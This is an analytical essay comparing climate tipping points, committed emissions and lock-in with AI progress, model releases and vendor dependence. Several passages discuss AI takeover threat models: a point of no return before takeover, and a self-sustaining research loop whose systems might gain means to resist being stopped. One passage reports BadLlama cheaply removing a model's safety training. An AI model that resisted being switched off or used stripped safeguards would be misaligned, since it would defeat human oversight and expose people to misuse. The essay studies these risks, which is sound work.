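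The IPCC's scenarios start from different amounts of emissions, and climate models calculate the warming for each. The OECD has drawn up four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and considers all four plausible. If progress stalls, AI systems still need a lot of human help and do tasks that take people hours. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The scenarios differ partly because of investment and chip supplies, and partly because it is unclear how much capability a given investment would buy. The warming caused by a given amount of CO2 (TCRE) is less uncertain.

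AI can also change the inputs to its own progress. If METR is right about Anthropic, better models are already helping to produce better methods, so any fixed relationship between inputs and capability would become outdated faster. Warming has feedbacks too, such as melting ice that exposes darker water, but climate scientists can study these as physical processes and include them in their models. Researchers have little evidence on how strong AI's feedback is or what would limit it.

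Researchers could still find a law of this kind, since AI research is young and the loss turned out to be more regular than many people expected. For now, forecasts of AI capability are most useful over about a year, when the two trends in the table differ by a factor of five. Beyond that, forecasters are assuming the trend will continue. Climate scientists in the 1970s could project a change of direction before it appeared in the temperature record, but AI researchers would probably learn of a plateau or a sudden acceleration only from the next few models.

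## Crossing a threshold and feeling its effects

A government that misjudges AI progress by a few years can often correct its rules later, but not if the mistake lets something irreversible begin. In the climate system, a change can become unavoidable (commitment) centuries before it happens (realisation). Several writers think AI could have a similar gap. The climate cases are based on measurements and physical models, whereas most claims about AI's points of no return are still inferences.

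### What would continue after net zero

Net-zero CO2 means that people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit. Scientists expect warming from CO2 to roughly stop at that point, because two slow processes cancel out. The surface hasn't finished warming in response to the present surplus of heat, so it would keep warming if the concentration of CO2 stayed constant. But land and sea would keep absorbing CO2, which would lower the concentration and shrink the surplus. The IPCC judged in 2021 that the temperature would probably change by less than 0.3°C in the half century or so after net zero. Past emissions therefore commit the world to little further warming from CO2, but the temperature would stay near its peak for centuries.

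Sea level would keep rising. The IPCC estimated that it will rise by 2 to 3 metres over 2,000 years if warming is limited to 1.5°C, and by 2 to 6 metres for 2°C. By comparison, sea level has risen by 23 cm since 1901.

If every AI developer stopped training new models tomorrow, capability would nearly stop growing, though users would still find better ways to prompt the models they had. The effects would continue for much longer if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations need decades to reorganise their work. In this respect, capability resembles temperature and diffusion resembles sea level. This analogy is an inference, and it is limited because a firm can decide to stop using a model.

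### Thresholds in the climate system

A tipping element is a large part of the climate system that can shift to a different state once warming passes a threshold. *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Staal et al., 2022) identified 16 of them. The paper counts a change as tipping if it keeps itself going beyond the threshold and has substantial effects, even if it takes thousands of years.

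A change keeps itself going when each turn of a feedback loop produces at least as much change as the turn before. Suppose an initial change of 1 causes a further change of *g*, which causes another of *g*², and so on. If *g* is less than one, the total is:

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*)

A *g* of 0.5 doubles the initial change, and a *g* of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Once *g* reaches one, the sum has no limit, and the change continues until something else stops it, such as the ice running out.

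Greenland's ice sheet has a loop of this kind. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Much of West Antarctica's ice rests on ground below sea level that slopes downwards inland. When the edge of this ice retreats, it reaches thicker ice, so more ice flows into the sea and the edge retreats further. The edge of Thwaites, one of West Antarctica's largest glaciers, was about 30 km from an underwater ridge where this could begin and retreating by about 1 km a year. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that the glacier's eventual collapse may already be inevitable.

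Most feedbacks never become that strong. When Arctic sea ice melts in summer, the dark water underneath absorbs more sunlight, which melts more ice. But the loss has stayed roughly proportional to total CO2 emissions and would probably stop if warming stopped, so summer sea ice isn't on the list of tipping points.

The table shows the 2022 estimates and ranges for four of the elements. The last column is from a 2025 assessment led by the University of Exeter, set out in Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* and, for reefs, *Case Studies*.

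| Tipping element | Threshold, 2022 estimate | Time to complete the shift | Threshold, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5°C (0.8–3.0) | 10,000 years (1,000–15,000) | Around 1.5°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5°C (1.0–3.0) | 2,000 years (500–13,000) | Around 1.5°C |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0°C (1.4–8.0) | 50 years (15–300) | Around 2.0°C |
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5°C (1.0–2.0) | About 10 years | 1.2°C (1.0–1.5) |

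The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm water north, and its collapse would make winters in north-western Europe much harsher. The central estimate of its threshold fell by half in three years, and any single number is closer to an expert's judgement than to a measurement. Global Tipping Points can't rule out that the world has already passed the threshold, because the observations cover too short a period and the models have biases. Armstrong McKay and colleagues also have low confidence in their estimate, and note that models tend to make the circulation too stable and leave out meltwater from Greenland.

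Reefs are the clearest case of people crossing a threshold and already seeing the effects. At the rate given earlier, human-caused warming passed the reefs' threshold of 1.2°C in about 2019. Between 2023 and 2025, a global bleaching event exposed more than 80% of warm-water reefs to damaging heat. If warming passes 1.5°C around 2030 and stays there, that may commit the Greenland ice sheet to collapse, but most of the ice will probably still exist in the year 3000. The two thresholds are only 0.3°C apart, so how soon people feel the effects depends much more on the system than on when they cross its threshold.

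### Crossing a threshold and coming back

The world can pass a tipping element's threshold without losing the element. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021) showed in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* that a slow system takes time to leave its old state, so the temperature may fall back below the threshold before the shift is complete. News reports often imply instead that the element is lost as soon as the world passes the threshold.

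They illustrated this with a simple model of the Atlantic circulation that has a threshold of 4°C. If warming peaks at 5°C and takes about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5°C, the circulation collapses to less than a quarter of its strength and stays there. If warming peaks at 6°C but settles within 1,150 years, the circulation weakens badly but then recovers, because the overshoot is shorter.

Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, had already worked out the trade-off. Close to the threshold, a system avoids tipping if:

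*R* × *t*² ≤ 16 ÷ *d*

Here *R* is the largest excess over the threshold, *t* is the time spent above it, and *d* is a property of the system that is larger when the system reacts faster. Time is squared, so an excess four times as large halves the time allowed above the threshold.

One example is a model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if the land reflects too much sunlight. The threshold is about 0.53 of incoming sunlight, and the land reflects 0.47 today. Exceeding the threshold by 0.02 for 11 units of time does no permanent harm, but exceeding it by 0.03 for 13.3 units stops the monsoon. In the model, the limit on *R* × *t*², where *R* is the excess and *t* is how long it lasts, is about 4.4. An excess of 0.01 could therefore last about 21 units without stopping the monsoon, and an excess of 0.04 only about 10.

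The rule is an approximation for small excesses. For larger ones, the time allowed falls faster, according to *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024), so quadrupling the excess could cut that time to between a half and a quarter of what it was. Random shocks can also tip a system that never quite reaches its threshold.

Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025), in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*, applied the idea to the 2022 list. If warming settles permanently at 2°C, four to seven elements will probably tip. If it peaks at 2°C but exceeds 1.5°C for only a century, two to four probably will. If it peaks below 2.5°C and exceeds 1.5°C for less than 30 years, it might be possible to avoid tipping any of them.

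That last result is probably too optimistic for coral reefs. It uses the older threshold of 1.5°C, whereas the newer central estimate is 1.2°C, and reefs react within about a decade. Global Tipping Points says that keeping reefs working on a meaningful scale would require warming to return below 1.2°C and eventually to 1°C. The Atlantic example has a similar weakness, because the 2021 model assumes that the circulation takes centuries to transition, whereas Armstrong McKay and colleagues' best estimate is 50 years. The time a system can spend above its threshold without tipping shrinks in proportion to its response time, so a faster circulation probably wouldn't survive a thousand-year overshoot.

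The calculations also leave out most of the ways one tipping element can affect another, and some of the overshoots would require removing CO2 faster than may ever be feasible. Still, they show that fast systems such as reefs limit how high the temperature can safely go, while slow systems such as ice sheets limit how long it can stay that high.

Scientists disagreed about how the public would interpret this result. Mongabay (2021) quoted Peter Cox, one of the researchers, saying "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another scientist, Steven Lade, worried that people would misread it as permission to wait a century.

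### Warning signs

Theory also suggests that an approaching threshold can be detected, because a stable system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as the threshold gets closer. Researchers measure this through autocorrelation, which is how closely each value in a record resembles the one before. If the autocorrelation from one month to the next is *a*, a disturbance shrinks by roughly a fraction 1 − *a* each month. A rise in *a* from 0.5 to 0.9 would mean that recovery had slowed from about 50% a month to about 10%.

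Armstrong McKay and colleagues report signs of this kind in Greenland, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. The signs show that a system is losing stability, but not when it would cross a threshold. The method also needs a long record of one system under similar conditions, which AI researchers don't have because the leading models and the tests change too often.

### When speed does the damage

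All these cases depend on the level of warming. In rate-induced tipping, a system could cope with any level if it had enough time, but it fails when conditions change too quickly. This part of climate theory bears most directly on the difference in pace between climate change and AI progress.

A simple model shows how it works. Let *x* be the state of the system and *λ* an outside condition that rises at a steady rate *r*:

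d*x*/d*t* = (*x* + *λ*)² − *μ*

If *λ* stops at any value, however high, the system has a stable state at *x* = −*λ* − √*μ*, so no level of *λ* is dangerous in itself. But the stable state moves as *λ* rises, and the system has to follow it. Writing *y* for *x* + *λ* gives:

d*y*/d*t* = *y*² − *μ* + *r*

This has a stable solution only if *r* is less than *μ*. At lower rates the system lags slightly, but at higher rates it falls too far behind and runs away. If *μ* is 0.04, a rate of 0.03 is safe but 0.05 is not, even if both would end at the same level.

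Some parts of the climate may behave like this. Microbes give off heat as they break down thawed soil, and if a carbon-rich region warms fast enough, that heat could build up faster than it escapes, which scientists call the "compost bomb". Armstrong McKay and colleagues have low confidence in their threshold for such a collapse. They add that corals may be able to adapt to slower warming, and that the speed of warming may also affect the death of northern forests.

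AI might have a similar limit, although this is an inference and nobody has measured one. In June 2026, organisations disclosed about as many software flaws as they would have in three and a half months at the earlier record rate. Security teams that could easily have handled these flaws over a year might not manage in a month. A backlog alone is only an overload, but it would resemble tipping if it made itself grow, for example if attackers used unrepaired flaws and the resulting emergencies left staff less time for repairs.

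If AI has a critical speed, slowing down would help even if AI eventually reached the same capability. It would also be a mistake to judge safety only by whether people could live with a given capability in the long run. But without an estimate of the critical speed, nobody can say whether Amodei's extra year or two would bring progress below it.

### The last date for action

A point of no return is the last moment when available action could still prevent an outcome. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster et al., 2018) formally defines it as the latest year in which the world can start a given policy and still have a chosen probability of meeting a chosen temperature target in 2100.

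For a two-thirds chance of staying below 2°C, the estimated point of no return is 2035 if the share of renewable energy rises by 2% a year from then on, and 2045 if it rises by 5% a year. Removing large amounts of CO2 late in the century would move the 2035 date to 2042. Requiring a 95% chance of success would bring it forward to 2022. The point of no return therefore depends on how fast people can act and how much risk they accept.

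The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C was 130 billion tonnes at the start of 2026, and emissions were 42 billion tonnes a year. If emissions fall to zero in a straight line, the total is half of 42 billion tonnes multiplied by the number of years, so staying within the budget would mean reaching zero in about six years. A more realistic 20-year decline would use 420 billion tonnes, so it would have had to begin about seven years earlier, in around 2019. If the world needs 20 years and can't remove CO2 afterwards, it passed the point of no return without any visible sign, about a decade before warming is due to reach 1.5°C.

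Some climate researchers think talk of tipping points does more harm than good. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue that it oversimplifies varied processes and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. The thresholds are too uncertain and abstract to serve as goals. The Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute says there is no evidence that the apocalyptic tone makes people act. Grist reported Kopp's view that emphasizing tipping points might have made sense 20 years ago, when the effects of warming were less obvious.

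They also object that people confuse temperature targets with properties of the climate. Governments chose 1.5°C in a negotiation, and the climate doesn't suddenly change there. The confusion is understandable because several estimated thresholds lie close to 1.5°C. But those estimates have wide ranges, and Global Tipping Points itself says that tipping becomes more likely with every 0.1°C. Someone who treats 1.5°C as a sharp threshold may take too much comfort at 1.4°C and give up at 1.6°C.

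In AI policy, a legal threshold can easily be mistaken for the point where a danger begins. The AI Act's compute threshold is convenient for legislators, but no known danger begins there. The phrase "point of no return" is useful only if the speaker specifies the outcome, the available action and the chance of success. Most such claims about AI specify at most one of these.

### Candidates in AI

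People have suggested that several changes in AI could become irreversible before their effects are obvious. The table covers four questions about each. Except for the fact that published copies can't be recalled, the answers are inferences from the arguments below, since nobody has observed most of these changes from beginning to end.

| Candidate | Measurable threshold | Delay before harm | Warning sign | Way back |
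|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of influence over the outcome | None | Possibly years | Fewer policies that could still work in time | None, by definition |
| Publication of a model's parameters | A clear event, but no clear level of danger | Days to years, or no harm at all | Tests before release, and closed models with the same abilities | None for the copies, though defences can improve |
| Self-sustaining AI research | In principle, a feedback of one | Probably months | A speedup that itself keeps growing | Limits on computing power, while people can still impose them |
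| Gradual disempowerment | None agreed | Years to decades | Governments and firms depend less on people's work | Easier early than late |
| Accumulating social harms | None agreed | Years to decades | Slower recovery from shocks | Depends on the harm |

### Influence that runs out early

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, wrote a 2020 essay titled *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. He argued that for people trying to reduce the risk, the important date is when they lose most of their ability to change the outcome. That could happen years before any visible takeover, just as a chess game can be lost many moves before checkmate.

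Kokotajlo's definition has the same structure as the 2018 climate definition, but without its numbers. Aengenheyster and co-authors could calculate a date because they had a temperature target, a model of warming and an assumed speed of action. Kokotajlo's date depends on who is acting and what they can do. If a dangerous system is two years away and a law to prevent it takes three years, the point of no return for that law passed a year ago. If officials can suspend models within weeks, as they did in the summer of 2026, the point of no return for a suspension is nearly two years away.

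A government can postpone some points of no return by preparing faster tools, much as a faster switch to renewable energy moves the climate point of no return from 2035 to 2045. It can't know the date precisely, though, because forecasts of when AI will have dangerous capabilities differ by years. The idea of a point of no return is also hard to test, because people can always claim that it has passed unnoticed or is still far away. The idea is more useful as a reason to compare how long a policy process takes with how much time may be left than as a claim that any particular year was the last chance.

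### Publishing a model's parameters

The release of an open-weight model is the best-documented irreversible step in AI. Nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. It can also happen without the developer intending it. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control of its safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) describes removing the safety training from one of Meta's published models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. If a company discovers a dangerous use of a model that runs only on its own servers, it can block that use for everyone. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch, which those who want to misuse the model have no reason to do.

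A company that overshoots the safe level, whatever that is, with a model on its own servers can limit the time spent above it by withdrawing the model. It can't do this after publishing the weights, so the safety of publishing depends almost entirely on how dangerous the model is. The value of waiting is also clearest here, because a developer that withholds a model today can still publish it next month, whereas publishing can't be undone.

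However, an irreversible release does not necessarily cause irreversible harm. A tonne of CO2 keeps warming the planet for centuries, while a published model may become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws it can find and obtain better models of their own. This works well for software, which people can fix quickly, but would work less well if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, because vaccines and protective equipment take longer to produce. Publishing a model also has benefits, because outside researchers can study it in ways that a company might not allow.

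Governments also get some warning, because closed models usually show an ability before open ones do, recently by about four months. But one developer's restraint may not change much if another publishes a similar model soon afterwards. The world is committed to the effects once the first capable developer publishes, so a country that wants to prevent a particular release has to persuade or stop every developer able to make it, including those abroad.

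### AI research that sustains itself

If AI systems improve AI research, that research produces better AI systems, which improve research further. The sum used for ice sheets also applies here. If each round of improvement causes a smaller one, the loop speeds up progress by a limited amount. If each round causes one at least as large, progress keeps accelerating until something outside the loop stops it, such as a shortage of chips or of quick experiments.

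Of the AI candidates, this one has the clearest threshold, at least in theory. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. This is consistent with METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. If the feedback had already had its full effect, a doubling would imply a *g* of about 0.5, and METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 would imply a *g* between about 0.2 and 0.7, still below one.

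That calculation is rough, and it can't rule out a stronger loop, because progress in a loop with *g* above one would also pass through twice the old speed as it accelerated. A better sign of a stronger loop would be a speedup that keeps growing while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay about the same. Few people outside the leading companies could check for this.

The delay between crossing the threshold and noticing the effects might be only months for AI, compared with millennia for Greenland's ice sheet. But a way back is easier to describe for AI, because AI research needs data centres that people own and can switch off. Amodei's proposed waiting period would lengthen each round of the loop without weakening the feedback, so a self-sustaining loop would still accelerate, but more slowly. The extra time could be valuable if people used it to decide whether to stop the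 loop. Their ability to stop it would also depend on rivals doing the same and on the systems not having gained the means to resist.

### Slow loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden jump in AI capability, through many small and individually reasonable decisions to replace human work with AI. Governments and firms serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems do most of what people used to do, that need weakens, and voting and consumer choice may not be enough to keep governments and firms serving people.

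They also think the losses would reinforce one another. A company that earns its income from AI could use the money to lobby for favourable rules, and those rules would help it replace more workers. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since some of their governments depend little on taxpayers and largely ignore them. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, which suggests that the outcome depends on the institutions a country already has.

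Armstrong McKay and colleagues' treatment of sea ice suggests asking whether people's influence would keep shrinking if AI stopped improving. If it would, the process resembles an ice sheet past its threshold. If influence would settle at a lower level, the process resembles the loss of summer sea ice, which is bad but has no point of no return. Kulveit and co-authors give reasons to expect the first, more dangerous outcome, but no measurements that would settle the question. An office that merely finds it expensive to stop using AI has not crossed such a threshold, because it can still stop if it accepts the expense.

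Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes more broadly between decisive and accumulative views of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity can't recover. On the decisive view, which is the usual one, the risk comes from an abrupt event caused by a highly advanced system. On the accumulative view, smaller harms such as misinformation, loss of privacy and economic disruption wear down a society's resilience over a long period, until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

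Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total. The comparison helps explain why people might ignore the danger. It is less useful for measuring the danger, because privacy breaches and biased decisions have no common unit like tonnes of CO2 in which to add them up. Kasirzadeh lists ways to look for a critical threshold, including expert opinion and regular monitoring, but leaves estimating it to other work.

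The two hypotheses also combine two separate questions: how suddenly an outcome becomes unavoidable, and how suddenly people feel it. Warming builds up gradually and may commit West Antarctica to collapse at a fairly definite point, but the full effect takes centuries or more. In Kokotajlo's case, the point of no return could pass quietly, while the takeover itself could be abrupt. The accumulative pathway also ends in a sudden collapse, so people may not see it coming despite the slow build-up.

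Slower recovery, which climate scientists already use as a warning sign, may also be the best sign that a society is losing resilience. A government could record how long hospitals take to restore services after each cyberattack, or how long a false story keeps circulating after a correction. If recovery took longer year after year, resilience would probably be falling even if no single incident looked serious. The record would be harder to interpret than one from an ice sheet, because AI would be changing the attacks at the same time.

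## How power plants and AI deployments bind later choices

Points of no return are rare. Far more often, people could still change course but don't, because they have spent money, written rules or formed habits that suit the old course. Climate researchers have studied this kind of lock-in for more than 25 years and can express part of it in tonnes of CO2. AI researchers have no such unit. An AI deployment can bind later choices even if the developer replaces its model within months, because the other layers of the deployment last much longer.

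### How fossil fuels became hard to leave

Carbon-saving technologies often spread slowly even where they appear to save money. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Unruh (2000) explained this through increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Manufacturers make it more cheaply at scale, engineers learn to improve it, buyers become confident that it will last, and companies develop other products that work with it.

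Unruh's main example is the car. In 1885 the petrol engine competed with steam and electricity to replace the horse, and it looked like the least promising option because it was noisy, complicated and dangerous. But petrol was a very cheap by-product of making kerosene, and a race in 1895 persuaded the carmaker Olds to switch to petrol engines. Once petrol cars had a lead, mass production lowered their price. Service stations, technical schools, motoring clubs and a powerful road-building lobby followed, so a rival needed much more than a better engine. Unruh calls such a combination of technologies and organisations a "techno-institutional complex", and says lock-in is persistent but not permanent.

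Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Lock-In*, divide the problem into physical, institutional and behavioural lock-in.

Physical lock-in comes from long-lived equipment. An existing coal plant has already been paid for, so its owner only has to cover fuel and maintenance, while a replacement must also cover the cost of construction. Suppose the old plant costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run and emits 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, while a new clean one costs $60 in total. A carbon tax would have to reach about $33 a tonne before replacing the old plant saved the owner money. In one assessment that Seto and colleagues review, the necessary price is up to $100 a tonne for coal plants and above $1,000 for petrol and diesel cars. Cars wear out sooner, but replacing one early costs a lot per tonne of CO2 avoided.

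Institutional lock-in comes from laws, subsidies and government agencies. People usually create it on purpose, unlike physical lock-in. Companies that profit from fossil fuels lobby for rules that favour them, and the resulting profits pay for more lobbying. Supporters of clean energy can do the same. A German law gave investors an incentive to build renewable power, the industry grew, and its associations then lobbied for renewables. Traditional power companies tried to overturn the policy, and their failure reassured investors and made the industry grow faster.

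Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. Someone who drives to work every day stops considering the bus, so information campaigns have little effect, and disrupting the routine works better. In one experiment, drivers given a free one-month bus pass were still taking the bus more often a month after it expired, although the longer-term effect is doubtful.

The three kinds reinforce one another. Drivers' habits support demand for petrol, which supports the companies that lobby for roads. If a government works on only one of the three, the other two may counteract its efforts.

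### The emissions that come with a new plant

Physical lock-in is the easiest to measure. A plant's committed emissions are the CO2 it will release if its owner runs it for a normal lifetime. A coal plant with a capacity of 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), running at 60% of its maximum output, produces:

1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.6 = 5.26 million megawatt-hours a year

At 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the plant emits about 4.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year, or 190 million tonnes over 40 years. That is less than two days of the world's current emissions, but one decision to build the plant leads to four decades of emissions. This example fits well with Seto and colleagues' rule of thumb that every 6 gigawatts of new coal capacity, or 12 gigawatts of gas, commits the world to about a billion tonnes.

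The total depends heavily on what the owner does later. It falls to 95 million tonnes if the plant closes after 20 years, and to 47 million if the plant also runs only half as much. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's power plants together will emit another 98 billion tonnes of CO2 if each lasts 20 years, 307 billion if each lasts 40, and 578 billion if each lasts 60.

Coal plants can run less without closing. Global coal capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025 while coal-fired generation fell by 0.6%, according to Global Energy Monitor's figures in IET's *Worldwide growth in coal plants continued in 2025 despite lower generation*. Output per unit of capacity therefore fell by about 4%. In China and India, new wind and solar power met almost all of the extra demand. Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025* points out that building coal plants without raising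 coal output makes each one less profitable. Lower use weakens physical lock-in, but it could strengthen institutional lock-in if owners ask governments for payments to keep idle plants open.

### Whether existing plants already exceed 1.5°C

*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) counted the power plants, factories, vehicles and heating systems that existed at the end of 2018. If people kept using this equipment as they had in the past, it would emit about 658 billion tonnes of CO2. Power plants that companies had proposed or begun to build would add 188 billion. The IPCC's remaining budget for a 50% to 66% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was then 420 to 580 billion tonnes, so existing equipment alone would exceed it.

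*Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5 °C warming* (Smith, Forster et al., 2019) models what would happen if, from the end of 2018, owners replaced each piece of fossil-fuel equipment with a zero-carbon alternative at the end of its life. The model gave a 64% chance that warming would stay below 1.5°C.

Smith and colleagues' scenario includes 195 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 715 billion tonnes of CO2, which is more than Tong and colleagues' total. The two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they differ on how much warming would follow. Smith and colleagues put human-caused warming in 2018 at 1.1°C, which left 0.4°C before the 1.5°C limit. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, 715 billion tonnes adds about 0.32°C, so the world stays below the limit if all other pollutants together add less than 0.08°C. To help meet that condition, they assumed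 that deforestation would stop at once and that livestock emissions would disappear within three years. These assumptions help show what the climate itself still allows, but no government is planning anything of the kind, and Tong and colleagues called the phase-out "idealized".

The disagreement matters less now, because seven years have passed. At about 42 billion tonnes a year, the world has emitted roughly 294 billion tonnes since the end of 2018. Even if all of it had come from the equipment in Tong and colleagues' count, that equipment would still emit about 364 billion tonnes. At the start of 2026, the world could emit only 130 billion more tonnes and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The same subtraction leaves 421 billion tonnes in Smith and colleagues' scenario, which would add about 0.19°C. Human-caused warming is already 1.37°C, only 0.13°C below the limit. This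 calculation is rough, partly because the studies measure past warming differently, but existing equipment would probably now take warming past 1.5°C if people run it for its full life. Smith and colleagues had found that waiting until 2030 would reduce the chance of staying within the limit to below half.

Owners can close plants early, so committed emissions depend on whether plants run for their full lives. Cui, Hultman and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals*, calculated that keeping warming well below 2°C would mean closing coal plants after about 35 years, even if nobody built another. For 1.5°C, Tong and colleagues put the limit below 25 years for power plants and industrial equipment, unless the plants and equipment ran much less. They also found that power and industry accounted for 79% of committed emissions but less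 than a quarter of the value of all the equipment. Governments that pay to retire equipment early would therefore avoid the most emissions for each dollar in those sectors. The total cost would be highest in China and India, where the average coal plant was only 11 or 12 years old in 2018, compared with almost 40 in the United States.

Burning the oil, gas and coal reserves that companies have already decided to extract would release about 936 billion tonnes of CO2, according to *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*. This is more than all the existing and proposed equipment in Tong and colleagues' count would emit, so some producers may be relying on customers who have not yet bought equipment that burns fuel.

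### How long each layer of AI lasts

Goldstein (2022) argues in *Unlocking lock in and path dependency* that researchers have focused too narrowly on infrastructure when studying lock-in. An AI deployment has several parts that are not usually considered infrastructure, and their lifetimes differ widely. The lifetimes in the table are approximate, and those for software and skills are judgements rather than measurements.

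| Layer | Typical life | What makes it hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Months as the leading or standard model, often longer for software developers | People and programs have adapted to its behaviour |
| Accelerator chips | Five or six years in company accounts, perhaps less in practice | Software written for one manufacturer's chips |
| Buildings and power supply | 15 to 40 years or more | Construction costs, grid connections, a fixed site |
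| Software built around one vendor | Years, across many models | Connections to data, tests, security approval |
| Staff skills and routines | Years | Habit and the cost of retraining |
| Contracts | One to three years for software, 15 to 20 for power | Penalties and minimum payments |
| Law | Decades | Legislators rarely revise it, and some firms benefit from it |

Accelerator chips, which do the calculations for training and running models, last a few years. Meta spreads the cost of its servers over five and a half years, and in 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five because of the pace of AI. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two or three years was more realistic. Companies reply that chips too slow for training can still run models for users. Even by the longer estimates, a chip lasts about as long as a laptop. Seto and colleagues contrast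 power plants with phones and computers, which people replace long before they stop working.

But customers can replace every chip and still depend on the manufacturer. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, released its programming software, CUDA, in 2007. Its customers have since bought many generations of chips, and much of their software still depends on CUDA. Unruh described the same dependence in personal computers. People replaced their machines every few years, yet Microsoft's DOS and Windows had been the standard for more than a decade, because anyone with a new operating system had to persuade both users and software firms to switch. Companies that can afford the engineers can use other chips. Google trains its models on chips of its own design, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. A hospital or a small firm probably can't afford to do this.

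Power contracts last far longer than chips. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. If leading models continue to last about seven weeks each, the contract will outlast around 150 of them. It gives Microsoft a reason to keep finding uses for a very large amount of computing power, though it does not tie the company to any particular model.

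Unruh cites an estimate that formal institutions, such as government and legal structures, change over decades, while customs and values change over centuries. Some customs change faster than that. Seto and colleagues note that attitudes to smoking changed within a generation or two. A law can lock in a technology that lawmakers never intended to favour. If a regulator approved one version of a medical AI system and required a full review of every new version, hospitals would have a reason to keep the old version even if the new one made fewer mistakes.

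### When the supplier withdraws the model

A coal plant's owner decides when to close it. Most users of closed AI models have no such choice, because the developer runs the model on its own servers and can retire it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and withdrew it from ChatGPT in June 2026. An office that had spent those six months testing the model and training staff to use it through ChatGPT would have finished just as it lost access. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software often keep access for longer.

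Users sometimes resist the retirement of an AI model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained, some because they had become attached to the older model's manner. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, when by its own count only about 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. This behavioural lock-in was weak. It delayed the retirement by about six months, and most people had moved on by then. A small group can still be strongly attached to a model, and the percentage doesn't measure how much losing it mattered to them.

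According to Seto and colleagues, people are most open to new habits when something disrupts the old ones, such as a new job or home. In a study of 14,000 Brussels residents, for example, researchers reported that recent movers were more likely to apply for energy subsidies. Retiring an AI model also disrupts habits and could prompt users to compare suppliers. But the supplier normally makes its own new model the default, so it is easiest for users to stay.

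Suppliers can also cut off a customer. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop offering its models in the code editor Cursor, after SpaceX bought Cursor's maker. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the end date, which gave Cursor and its users 76 days. Cursor offers models from several developers, so losing one supplier need not stop its users' work. With the same notice, a firm that had built its product on OpenAI's models alone would have had to choose a replacement, rewrite its instructions to the model and test everything again.

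The usual concern in energy is that old equipment will stay in use too long, whereas an AI company may withdraw a model too early while its customers still depend on the company.

### A new model from the same company

Rapid replacement of AI models may prevent lock-in, because each new model gives customers a chance to leave their provider. The best evidence would be how many customers leave when a new model is released.

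In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, asked businesses whether they had changed AI models or suppliers over the previous year. It found that 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, only 11% had changed supplier, and the rest had changed nothing.

Short model lives may even encourage customers to stay. A firm gains by switching if:

*s* × *T* > *K*

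Here *s* is the monthly benefit of using the better model, *T* is the number of months for which it stays better, and *K* is the one-off cost of switching. Suppose switching to a rival's model would save a firm $20,000 a month but cost $100,000 in rewriting and testing. The switch pays for itself after five months. If the firm expects its present supplier to catch up within two months, switching would lose $60,000, so the firm does better to wait for the next release. With a coal plant, *T* can be decades, so even an expensive replacement may eventually pay for itself.

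Under the same formula, switching is worthwhile when *K* is small. If the move costs $10,000, the firm gains $30,000 in those two months and may well move again later. The effect of fast turnover therefore depends on the cost of switching, which varies widely. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can change to another in a minute, but a bank that has connected a model to its customer records, trained its staff and satisfied its auditors would need much longer.

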